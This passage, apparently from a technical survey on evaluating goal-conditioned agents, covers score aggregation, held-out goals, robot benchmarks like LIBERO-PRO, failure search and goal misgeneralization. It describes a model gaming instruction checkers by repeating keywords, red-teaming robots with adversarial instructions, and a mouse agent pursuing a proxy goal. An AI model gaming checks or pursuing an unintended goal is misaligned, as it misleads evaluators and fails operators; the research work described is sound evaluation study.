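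Gilewicz and colleagues also improved the level-by-level comparison by estimating how large a difference chance would produce. For each method, they pooled 40 attempts per terrain from five training runs. On a terrain with a 50% success rate, two identical methods would typically differ by about 9 percentage points. Without this estimate, a reader could mistake noise for a difference in the methods' strengths.

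### Three agents in three orders

Suppose three agents, C, D and E, attempt the same 100 tasks. Each agent has its own 10 worst tasks, 15 somewhat better ones and 75 best ones, with these success rates:

| | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 tasks | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Next 15 tasks | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Best 75 tasks | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| **Average** | **82%** | 72% | 60% |
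| **20th percentile** | 40% | **80%** | 60% |
| **Average over worst 10%** | 10% | 0% | **60%** |

Each agent ranks first on one score, second on another and last on the third. C has the best average because it is perfect on three-quarters of the tasks. D has the best 20th percentile because its ten complete failures all lie below the cutoff. E has the best tail because it is mediocre on every task.

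Agent C is the best choice if the operator's requests resemble the test tasks and failures do little harm, because it completes the most tasks. D suits an operator who can avoid its ten bad tasks. If an adversary picks the tasks, only E has more than a 10% chance of success.

### Choosing groups that flatter

A tester who picks the groups can influence the result, and percentiles are especially sensitive to group sizes. Suppose an agent fails every task of one kind and scores 80% on everything else. If those tasks make up 8% of the test set, the 10th percentile is 80%. If they make up 12%, the 10th percentile is zero, although the average falls only from 74% to 70%. The XLand designers also made such choices when they gave every group equal weight, but they defined the groups in advance by formula, which left less room for adjusting them to suit an agent.

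Group averages can also hide failures within a group. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) lists a success rate and a 95% interval for each test problem, so readers can check for such failures. In one maze, a training method reached a red key 62% of the time but a red ball and a red square only 2% of the time each. A table with one row per maze would show only the average, 22%, which is far from the rate for any of the three goals.

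The choice of difficulty has a similar effect. Gilewicz and colleagues used terrains at a quarter of full difficulty for their main results, because most of the robots rarely succeeded on the hardest ones. On one robot, the best method succeeded on 60% of the easier terrains and 5% of the full-difficulty ones. They published both figures, but a reader who saw only the first could think the robot was far more capable than the second suggests.

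### Normalisers that change

A normalised score depends on the best known result, which rises when someone trains a better agent. An agent that earns 300 points where the record is 400 scores 75%. If a new agent earns 600, the first agent's score drops to 50%, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

New records can reverse a ranking by minimum score. Suppose agent F earns 60 and 40 points on two tasks, agent G earns 50 on each, and the record on both is 100. G has the better minimum, 50% to 40%. If the record on the first task then rises to 200, F's scores become 30% and 40% and G's become 25% and 50%, so F has the better minimum.

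In XLand, the normalisers for the validation tasks, which guided training, changed with each generation. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* treats this as unavoidable, since finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem. The published results used a fixed set of reference agents, which made the generations comparable, but the references became outdated. The final median of 112% means the agent beat the reference agents on at least half of the test set.

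The Adaptive Agents Team's normalisers have a different weakness, which is that they can give poor performance a high score. If the copy with extra training satisfies a goal for only 10 of 300 time steps, an agent that manages 9 steps scores 90%. An operator who needs the goal to stay true would call both failures. Rutherford and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their single-agent tests by using pass-or-fail levels and checking that each one is solvable, so the best possible success rate is fixed at 100%. Their check is weaker when four robots share a map, because it considers each robot's path separately. Two robots could each have a clear path and still block each other in a narrow corridor.

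### Agents without a rank

Under the XLand rule, none of the agents C, D and E is better than another, because the order of each pair changes somewhere between the 0th and 50th percentiles. With 51 comparisons, a single noisy one can prevent a ranking. For much of training, the XLand team compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and one agent replaced another only if it was at least as good at all three and better at one of them. To pick the single agent that the next generation would imitate, they instead used participation in the early generations and the 10th percentile in later ones.

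The Adaptive Agents Team tried to turn a partial order into a score when choosing training settings. They used Nash averaging to compare agents' median results after different numbers of tries. This method treats the comparison as a game in which one side picks agents and the other picks the tests that are hardest for them. Two agents can get different scores even when neither is at least as good as the other on every test, although the team states that their scores would be the same. Suppose one agent scores 50% on the first try and 90% after several, and another scores 10% and 95%. Both do worse on the first try, so the side that picks tests puts all its weight there, and the agents' final scores are 50% and 10%.

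Statistical tests can leave agents unranked too. Gilewicz and colleagues place a method in the top group if it isn't significantly worse than the best one. On one robot, the best method averaged 91%. A method that averaged 70% was in the top group, while another that averaged 90% was not. The first method's results varied so much between training runs that, with only five runs, its gap from the best method wasn't significant. The second method's results hardly varied, so even a gap of one point was significant.

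Sometimes it is right to leave agents unranked. Agents C, D and E have different strengths, so any single score that ranks them must favour one kind of use. A tester who needs one winner can name the deciding score before the test and publish the full list of percentiles with it, so that operators with other needs can choose a different agent.

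## Experiments with goals held out of training

The Craftax agents trained on every goal in their test, so we can't tell from their scores what would happen if an operator asked for something else. To study this, researchers hold goals out, meaning they exclude some goals from training and then test the agent on them. Scores often fall sharply. One widely used robot model completes 97% of attempts on a popular benchmark, but about a quarter at best when it is told to do a different task in the same scene.

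### Three kinds of split

Suppose the delivery robot trains only in the east wing of its building. Its testers could hold goals out in three ways:

| Split | Training goals | Test goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 1,000 random spots in the east wing | other random spots in the east wing |
| New combinations | "collect the post" and "go to room 214", separately | "collect the post, then take it to room 214" |
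| New region | spots in the east wing | spots in the west wing |

A same-distribution split shows whether the robot has learned more than a list of routes. A new-combination split shows whether it can combine skills it practised separately. Researchers also use this split on language models. For example, they train a model to control one attribute of its text at a time, then test it on two at once. A new-region split shows whether the robot can handle places unlike any in its training data.

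### What the statistics cover

If the robot reaches 299 new spots in the east wing without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1% of the spots there. This calculation requires that the spots are drawn at random and that nobody has adjusted the robot to suit them. A same-distribution split is meant to test this kind of claim about the failure rate.

The same arithmetic works in the west wing, but the result applies only to that wing. Testers who hold out a region usually want to know how the robot copes with unfamiliar places in general. For that claim, 299 spots in one wing count as a single sample, which the testers didn't pick at random. New combinations have the same problem, since a robot that succeeds at collecting and delivering post may still fail at errands that involve waiting for a signature.

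A guarantee also weakens if real requests follow a different distribution from the test goals. Let v be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of goals. Average success on real requests is then at most v lower than average success on the test distribution. If the test average is 95% and v is 0.1, the robot will average at least 85% in use. If every real request falls outside the tested region, v is 1 and average success could be as low as zero.

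Theory about training meets the same limit. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, bounded how far an agent that learns from recordings can fall short of an expert on new goals:

shortfall ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² × (imitation error + error in the estimated expert + distribution shift + sampling error)

Here R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. More data shrinks the sampling error but not the distribution shift, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the training and test goals don't overlap. When they don't overlap and γ = 0.98, the shift term alone is 200 times the worst possible shortfall. Researchers can still use the bound to look for better training methods, but not to guarantee how well an agent will perform on goals in a new region.

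Even a randomly chosen held-out set measures only average success. Suppose testers hold out 20 of the original 100 rooms, and the trained robot is agent B, which never reaches ten of the 100. On average, the test will include two of those ten rooms, and B will score about 90%. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the test includes none of them and B scores 100%.

### New positions and new tasks in Meta-World

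Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching and sweeping, tests new goals and new tasks separately. According to the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* page, the ML1 test keeps the same task but uses new goal positions. ML10 and ML45 hold out five whole tasks, each with 40 goal positions that the agent has never seen. The multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, reuse the 50 training positions for each task, so their scores aren't comparable with those from ML10 and ML45.

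An agent may practise on each test goal before the attempts that count toward its ML score. In the sample code, it gets ten practice episodes per goal and then three scored attempts. The score therefore measures how quickly the agent learns a new task, not whether it would carry out an unfamiliar request the first time.

If an agent never fails on 40 random new positions, the tester can conclude that it fails on at most 7% of positions for that task. Five held-out tasks are too few to support a similar claim about new tasks. The official score averages over the five, so complete failure on one of them lowers the score by only 20 points. The evaluation code also returns a success rate for each task, which researchers can publish without extra work.

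### The gap in 2023

Yang and colleagues also built one of the first benchmarks for unfamiliar goals in offline learning, where an agent learns only from recordings. It has 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm or hand. Nine use goals from the same region as the training data, and 17 change the region of the goal, the starting position or both. In one group, the robot pushes a box around the right side of a table in every training run, and the tests also include the left side. Each task has 200 random goals. The table shows average success rates for five training methods, including GOAT, which Yang and colleagues proposed.

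| Training method | Familiar region | Unfamiliar region |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GoFAR | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL+HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |

GoFAR beat CQL+HER by 15 points on goals in familiar regions but lost by 6 on goals in unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar goals would have favored the wrong method for new goals. GoFAR's largest drop came in a task where the arm had to lift an object. Its success rate was 95.2% for the low targets used in training and 7.6% for the high targets held out of it.

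GOAT imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to good results. It also gives more weight to situations where several copies of its value estimate disagree, and these situations tend to be rare in the data. Its success rate averaged 67.9%, but ranged from 99% for reaching to the left side to 29% for sliding a puck to far targets.

Far targets may be harder even for an agent that has practised them, which may explain part of that gap. Difficulty should matter less in a left-right split, because the two sides are closer to mirror images. GOAT's success at pushing a box was 95.9% when the box and target were both on the side seen in training, and 61.1% when both were on the other side.

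### New definitions of success

A goal can also be new because the operator changes what counts as success. The operator might care where a cube ends up but not which way it faces, or the reverse. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, trained agents to accept this choice as an input. The operator supplies a target state and marks which parts of it have to match. In their main test, the state is a list of 28 numbers describing a robot arm and a cube, and the agent trains on many random selections of these numbers.

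They then gave one trained agent seven definitions of success, with 100 attempts at each. For six of them, the target states came from recordings kept out of training. For comparison, they ran an agent trained to match all 28 numbers at once.

| What has to match | Trained to match everything | Trained on varied selections |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
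| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The flexible agent has a higher average than the other agent (81% versus 68%) but a lower worst result (29% versus 52%). An operator who needs to place and turn the cube correctly should choose the other agent despite its lower average.

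The seven definitions also differ in how new they were to the agent. Most training selections consisted of one or more runs of neighbouring numbers, each at least about four numbers long. The gripper's position and rotation occupy five neighbouring numbers, so the agent could have practised that exact definition. The cube's position and rotation occupy two shorter runs with a gap between them, so no selection of this kind could consist of just those numbers. This may help explain the 29%, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent succeeded every time on the cube's position alone, which takes only three numbers and is also too short for such a selection.

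### LIBERO-PRO and robots that repeat their training

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The standard test reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions and objects and slightly different starting positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *LIBERO-PRO* that high scores on this test mostly reflect memorization. When they removed the salad dressing, a model still reached for where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before.

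Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Swapping objects on the table requires a new movement to reach the same goal. When the task changes, the scene stays the same and the new task stays within the range of objects and actions in the training data. In a test of a new combination, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction included both tasks.

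Newer models have since been evaluated on the same tests. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) introduced PatchWAM, and *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) presented a small model trained on rearranged scenes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B by trial and error, without demonstrations. The table gives published success rates for these models and the older π0 and π0.5, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

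| Model | Standard LIBERO | Reworded instruction | Objects swapped | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 96.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| RageVLA s1 | 96% | 93% | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on LIBERO | 74.4% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Qwen comes last on the standard test but first on the test with different tasks. The test with reworded instructions doesn't show whether a robot ignores its instruction, because a robot that does so also passes. The benchmark's official total can also hide this problem, since it averages over all the kinds of change. OpenVLA, another older model, has a total of 52% despite scoring zero on every test with swapped objects or a different task.

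*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average success rate of 45% on the swapped-object and different-task tests, against 11% for π0.5. A coding agent in *RHO* (2026), which writes control programs and had no neural-network training on LIBERO, also averaged 45% on such tests, with results from 12% to 62%. The lowest result shows that written programs can overfit too. It came from moving objects in one group of tasks, where the agent had fitted its grasping routine too closely to the original positions.

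Milder changes cause smaller drops. LIBERO-Plus, a related benchmark, mainly alters what the robot sees, such as the camera angle and lighting. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 of these variants.

### A robot that received the old instruction

Some of the lowest scores may come partly from the test software. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual programs for running LIBERO-PRO read the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot then receives the old instruction while the test checks the new goal, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would score close to zero.

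Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which published results have this fault. They cite an independent rerun of π0.5, from an online discussion thread, in which success on different tasks rose from 4% to 26% when the robot received the new instruction. A fall from 97% to 26% would still be a serious failure to generalize, but a score near zero can't by itself show that π0.5 ignores instructions.

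Singh and Kanjilal avoided this problem in their own tests, but RageVLA had a different advantage. Its training data included over 130,000 generated demonstrations, most with objects placed almost anywhere within the robot's reach. Swapped objects are therefore close to another sample from RageVLA's training distribution, while for π0.5 they are a new region. This means the same test can be a different kind of split for different agents. RageVLA also learned from all 130 LIBERO tasks, some of which may closely resemble the changed ones. Singh and Kanjilal don't claim that it can handle goals beyond LIBERO.

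They also measured how success changes with distance from the training positions. They ran both models on ten tasks with the object moved along one axis of the table, with 200 attempts at each distance.

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

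At 35 cm, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in half of the tasks. RageVLA's success rate on the remaining tasks is 83%, and π0.5's is still zero. An operator can learn more from a table like this than from a single held-out score, because it shows how much conditions can differ from those in the training data before the robot becomes unreliable.

### IFBench and unfamiliar writing constraints

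Language models have a similar test. IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise constraints on its answer, such as a word limit, all drawn from 25 templates. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new constraints, such as using twice as many statements as questions, and attached them to 300 user requests. On this benchmark, IFBench, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

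Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models on the IFEval templates plus 29 other constraints that appear in neither benchmark.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 87.8% | 53.7% |

Tülu scores higher on the constraints it was trained on, and Qwen scores higher on the new ones. Both scores define success narrowly, because the checking programs test only whether an answer meets the constraint. When another language model judged the answers without considering the constraints, it rated Tülu's answers from before the training higher. In one extreme case, a trained model answered a maths problem by repeating the required keywords over and over.

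Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranks Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%. If all 58 constraints carried equal weight, a model could reach that average while failing nine of them every time. The constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them, and a high score may no longer measure how well a model follows constraints that are new to it.

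### Novelty or difficulty

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between IFEval and IFBench as overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so a model could score lower on them without having memorized anything. To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester has to compare agents on the same test goals, some trained on those goals and some not.

They ran an experiment of this kind with the numbers inside the constraints. For example, one model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range, so the unfamiliar numbers did affect performance. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as the one trained on the test range alone, and often better.

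Tang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for robots. They first trained Qwen on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and held out the fourth, which has longer tasks. The model averaged about 72% success on the three training groups and 39% on the held-out one, a gap of 33 points. When they trained it on all four groups, success rose to 53% on the long tasks and about 81% on the others, which still left a gap of 28 points. So most of the original gap probably came from the length of the tasks.

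Their later experiments also show how much a held-out score depends on what the tester holds out. After extra training on two tasks from another simulator, RoboDojo, the model succeeded in 37.3% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a benchmark it had never trained on. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at its two training tasks but only 6 of 520 at the others. Task length also matters, since 370 of the 540 attempts ended when the model ran out of room for its record of the episode.

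### How test goals leak into training

Test goals can resemble training goals so closely that memorization is enough to reach many of them. Suppose the delivery robot trains on 1,000 random spots on a floor 30 metres square, and a test attempt succeeds if the robot stops within half a metre of its target. About 58% of the floor lies within half a metre of some training spot, so a robot that had memorized 1,000 routes and always took the one ending nearest to its target would pass about 58% of a random held-out test. That figure is a sound estimate of its success on random spots in the east wing, but it would be misleading as evidence about the west wing.

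Developers can also leak information by using the test goals to choose between versions of an agent. If they try 20 versions on the same 40 goals, and each version has a true success rate of 70%, the highest score will typically be about 83%. To prevent this, they can choose a version using one set of goals and test it once on another. They can also allow for the number of comparisons when deciding how many goals to use. By Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, 1,337 goals are enough to estimate all 20 averages within 5 points at 95% confidence, compared with 738 for a single version.

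Testers often don't know what a large pretrained model was trained on. The data may include a public benchmark and discussions of its answers. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by attaching their constraints to real user requests that had not been released, and by keeping the training and test constraints separate. These precautions work best while a benchmark is new. Later, testers need to write new goals or keep some private.

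### Keeping a minimum distance

A minimum distance between training and test goals removes near-duplicates. The XLand team used a measure of distance between games to keep its test games away from the training ones, and Zhou and colleagues require each changed task to differ from the original by more than a set amount. It is easier to set the test goals aside before training, for example by reserving a whole corridor, because once 1,000 training spots are scattered over the floor, only about 3% of it is more than a metre from all of them.

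A minimum distance also changes the evaluation distribution, because the remaining goals are no longer a random sample of the original space. The tester should therefore report the result separately from the score on random goals. The choice of distance matters because goals that seem close together can differ greatly in difficulty, as the arrow-count goals in Craftax did.

Another check is to change the goal input and see whether the behaviour changes. If a robot does equally well with a nonsense instruction, its score is no evidence that anyone can steer it. Singh and Kanjilal ran a similar test on RageVLA, which receives a list of object positions along with the camera images. When they shuffled the positions but left the images unchanged, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The robot was evidently using the list rather than replaying a memorized movement.

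### When most requests are familiar

Failures on strange goals can matter little for average success if users mostly ask for familiar things. Suppose 5% of requests are for different tasks, and π0.5 completes 26% of those, as in the independent rerun. Its overall average would be 93%, compared with 74% for Tang and colleagues' Qwen model. Qwen would have the higher average only if more than 42% of requests were for different tasks, or more than 28% using π0.5's published score of 0.75% on those tasks.

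The argument holds only if the surroundings are familiar as well as the request. Moving an object by 14 cm cut π0.5's success rate to about 60%, although it didn't make the request unusual. Failures on unfamiliar goals must also have minor consequences. A robot that stops and asks for help takes some of its operator's time, but one that responds to a new instruction by carrying out an old task may do damage. Longer jobs are also more likely to include an unfamiliar request. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being unfamiliar, 23% of five-step jobs will include at least one such step.

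Past requests can also misrepresent what users want. People who find that a robot can't do something stop asking for it, so the log fills up with goals the robot already handles well. A developer who relies on the log should ask users what they gave up on, or look at the requests from their first few days with the robot.

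## Searching for the goals and environments where an agent fails

Random tests become less useful as an agent improves, because they rarely include the few goals it still fails at. A tester can instead predict which goals or environments the agent will fail in and test those. In simulation, this approach has found failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing. Developers also use it in training, which can keep an agent from learning the wrong goal.

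### Why random tests miss rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stay standing. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 91% chance of showing no falls. A tester needs about 330,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's training took, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

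The problem is worse when failures are severe. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. The formula for tests without a failure implies that the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are safe enough.

Random tests also can't rank agents that rarely fail. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. By the end of the random tests, 36 of them had never fallen, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of these over another. The fall rate went up and down during training, so the latest version wasn't necessarily the safest.

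### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A predictor of failures has to learn from examples, and a good agent supplies very few. Uesato and colleagues took the examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. Their search has four steps:

1. Keep the training log, which records each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
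2. Train a neural network on the log to predict the chance of failure from a given starting condition.
3. Draw many new starting conditions at random, and run the final agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

The predictor doesn't need to estimate the final agent's failure rate accurately. If it overestimates every chance of failure by the same factor, it still picks the same starting conditions.

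Besides the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car, counting it as a failure if the car hit a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Agent | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

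For the humanoid, the search cut the time needed to find a failure from about 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search considered 1,000 candidates per episode for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid. With ten times as many candidates, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell further, to 3 for the car and 11 for the humanoid.

A simpler search reruns the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the humanoid, it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one of the five agents none of the old failures happened again. An agent can learn to handle the poses it fell from and still have the underlying weakness.

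### From found failures to a failure rate

The share of failures in a directed search is far higher than in ordinary use, because the tester has picked hard cases. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each failure according to how much the search over-represents it:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed tests

Here n is the number of tests, p(x) is the probability of case x in ordinary use, and q(x) is the probability that the search picks it. The estimate is unbiased if the search has some chance of picking every case that can occur and fail.

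Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true chance of failure. They use the predicted chance in place of f(x). The square root gives a larger share of the tests to cases that look fairly safe. A case with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth as many tests as an equally common case that always fails. Without the square root, it would get a hundredth as many.

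Suppose the predictor for the delivery robot flags 1% of goals as risky, and the robot fails on 20% of those and on no others. The true failure rate is 0.2%. With 1,000 random tests, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, about 70% of the rate. If the tester runs 500 tests on flagged goals and 500 on the rest, the robot fails about 100 of them. Flagged goals come up 50 times as often as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is still about 0.2%, but the standard error falls to 0.018 points.

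Suppose the predictor has a blind spot, and the robot also fails on 0.1% of the unflagged goals, so the true rate is about 0.3%. With 61% probability, none of the 500 unflagged tests fail, and the estimate stays near 0.2%. If one fails, it counts almost double, and the estimate rises to about 0.4%. The estimate is still correct on average, but its standard error is 0.14 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.17 points of a random test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger for language models, where neglected failures can get such large weights that the estimate becomes useless.

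In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the predictor was good enough to avoid this. The weighted estimate needed 750 episodes for the car to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 compared with 510,000. These savings are smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. As a safeguard, they suggest running a random test alongside the search and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

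### From starting conditions to goals

Uesato and colleagues searched over track shapes and standing poses, and each agent had one fixed task. The mathematics also works if x includes a goal, and the training log of a goal-conditioned agent already records the goal of each attempt. But a search over goals has to exclude impossible ones, or it will select goals that no agent could reach, such as the bricked-up rooms. Uesato and colleagues had a similar concern about impossible poses, so they used poses from another agent's successful runs.

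*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the goal in one of its searches. A simulated car has to park in a given slot, and the search chooses the slot, the car's starting position and which other slots are occupied. A predictor learns from the training log how an episode unfolds step by step, including how the agent acts. It then simulates several episodes for each candidate test and estimates the chance of failure. On average, 14.5 of the 50 tests proposed by the best version of the search revealed new failures, compared with 0.5 for random tests. The best search with a simpler predictor, which maps each candidate test directly to a chance of failure, found 11.2.

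The predictor was much weaker on new goals. Given one parking attempt that fails and one that succeeds, it ranked the failure as riskier about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of attempt and 81% of the time with starting positions outside the training range. For slots missing from its training data, it did so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A search that relies on the log may therefore work worst on held-out goals.

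Xu and colleagues also checked whether earlier failures persist. When they reran logged parking attempts with the final agent, about 60% of the recorded failures no longer occurred. In their humanoid test, 439 recorded failures became successes, but 406 recorded successes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they suggest that training can cause new failures as well as remove old ones.

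If a tester can place the agent anywhere, a much quicker check is possible. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to reach any cell of an 8-by-8 grid and then ran them from every start to every goal. Success averaged 44% and ranged from 26% to 67% across training runs. For each goal, Dash then counted the neighbouring cells from which the agent would step directly onto the goal. If there are none, the agent can't reach that goal from any other cell. Flagging every goal that the agent would enter from at most half of its neighbours caught 93% of the low-success goals, and 92% of the flagged goals did have low success. The check takes at most four queries per goal, compared with 63 full runs. It misses goals that the agent would enter from a neighbouring cell but can't get near, for example because it gets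 stuck in a loop on the way.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2026 paper on testing agents that rarely fail, assumes that failures cluster and first tests the settings that seem hardest. This would help more with a robot that fails throughout one corridor than with the Craftax agent that could hold exactly two or four arrows but almost never one or three.

Developers also search for goals during training. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), a second agent explores each environment and earns rewards for reaching states that would be hard goals for the first. The first agent then trains on the states that make moderately difficult goals. Because the second agent has visited them all, every goal is possible, although the first agent may not be able to reach it.

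### Searching over instructions

For robots that take written instructions, a tester can keep the task fixed and search for wordings that make the robot fail. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and asked it for challenging instructions. They included the instructions that made the robot fail as examples in the next request. On the benchmark CALVIN, the robot's average success fell from 90% on the original instructions to 53% on the new ones. Many of the failures also occurred in a second robot model that was not used in the search.

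On another benchmark, RLBench, success fell from 79% to 3%. GPT-4o had received no examples of failures there, so the drop reflects the robot's fragility more than the quality of the search. Neither figure is an estimate of how often users' instructions would fail, since nobody knows how likely users are to choose these wordings. Some wordings are also ambiguous. One instruction for turning a red block to the right was "Rotate the position of the red block toward the right", which could also mean moving it.

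Searches can return many versions of one failure, so newer methods also reward variety. Tong, He and colleagues (2026) reward varied instructions in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) rewards varied scenes, and looks for failures that differ in the activity they produce inside the robot's neural network.

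### When a search finds nothing

A single goal that the agent can never reach disproves the claim that it reaches every goal. To disprove a claim such as "at least 90% success on every goal", the tester first has to retest the suspect goal with new attempts, as with the lowest-scoring room.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The tester can't use the formula for random tests that find no failures, because the search didn't draw its cases from p(g). The strength of the evidence depends on how often the search finds failures that exist. Suppose half of all agents of a certain type have a serious failure. If the search detects such failures 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the tested agent has one from 50% to 17%. If it detects them 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

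A tester can measure this detection rate on agents with known failures. Uesato and colleagues ran their search on ten agents whose failures random testing could also find, given up to five million episodes per agent, and the search found failures quickly every time. This is good evidence that the search works on similar agents, but weaker evidence that it works on an agent whose failures are too rare for random testing to find, or one that fails in ways its earlier versions did not. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents.

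### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Some agents fail because they competently pursue a goal that their developers didn't intend, a problem called goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. In these mazes, a mouse that pursues the proxy goal of reaching the corner does just as well as one that pursues the true goal of reaching the cheese. The two goals require different behavior only in "distinguishing" mazes, where the cheese is somewhere else.

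In this experiment the environments vary, but the developers' intended goal is always for the mouse to reach the cheese. The mouse doesn't receive a goal as input.

The table gives three scores for each of two hypothetical mice. In this example, the cheese is in the corner in 95% of the mazes, elsewhere in 1%, and walled off in the remaining 4%.

| | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Average success | Worst-case success | Largest regret |
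|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking mouse | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0 points |
| Corner-seeking mouse | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100 points |

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return but in practice stops short of the maximum. Let ε be the shortfall tolerated and α the share of distinguishing mazes, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy that always pursues the proxy goal is within ε of the best possible average. Such a policy is optimal in all the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If ε is 2% and no more than 2% of the mazes are distinguishing, training could stop at the corner-seeking mouse, which would fail completely in a building where the cheese is never in the corner.

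The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which goal an agent will learn. It compares over 100 ways of training agents and tests each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### The guarantee from minimax regret

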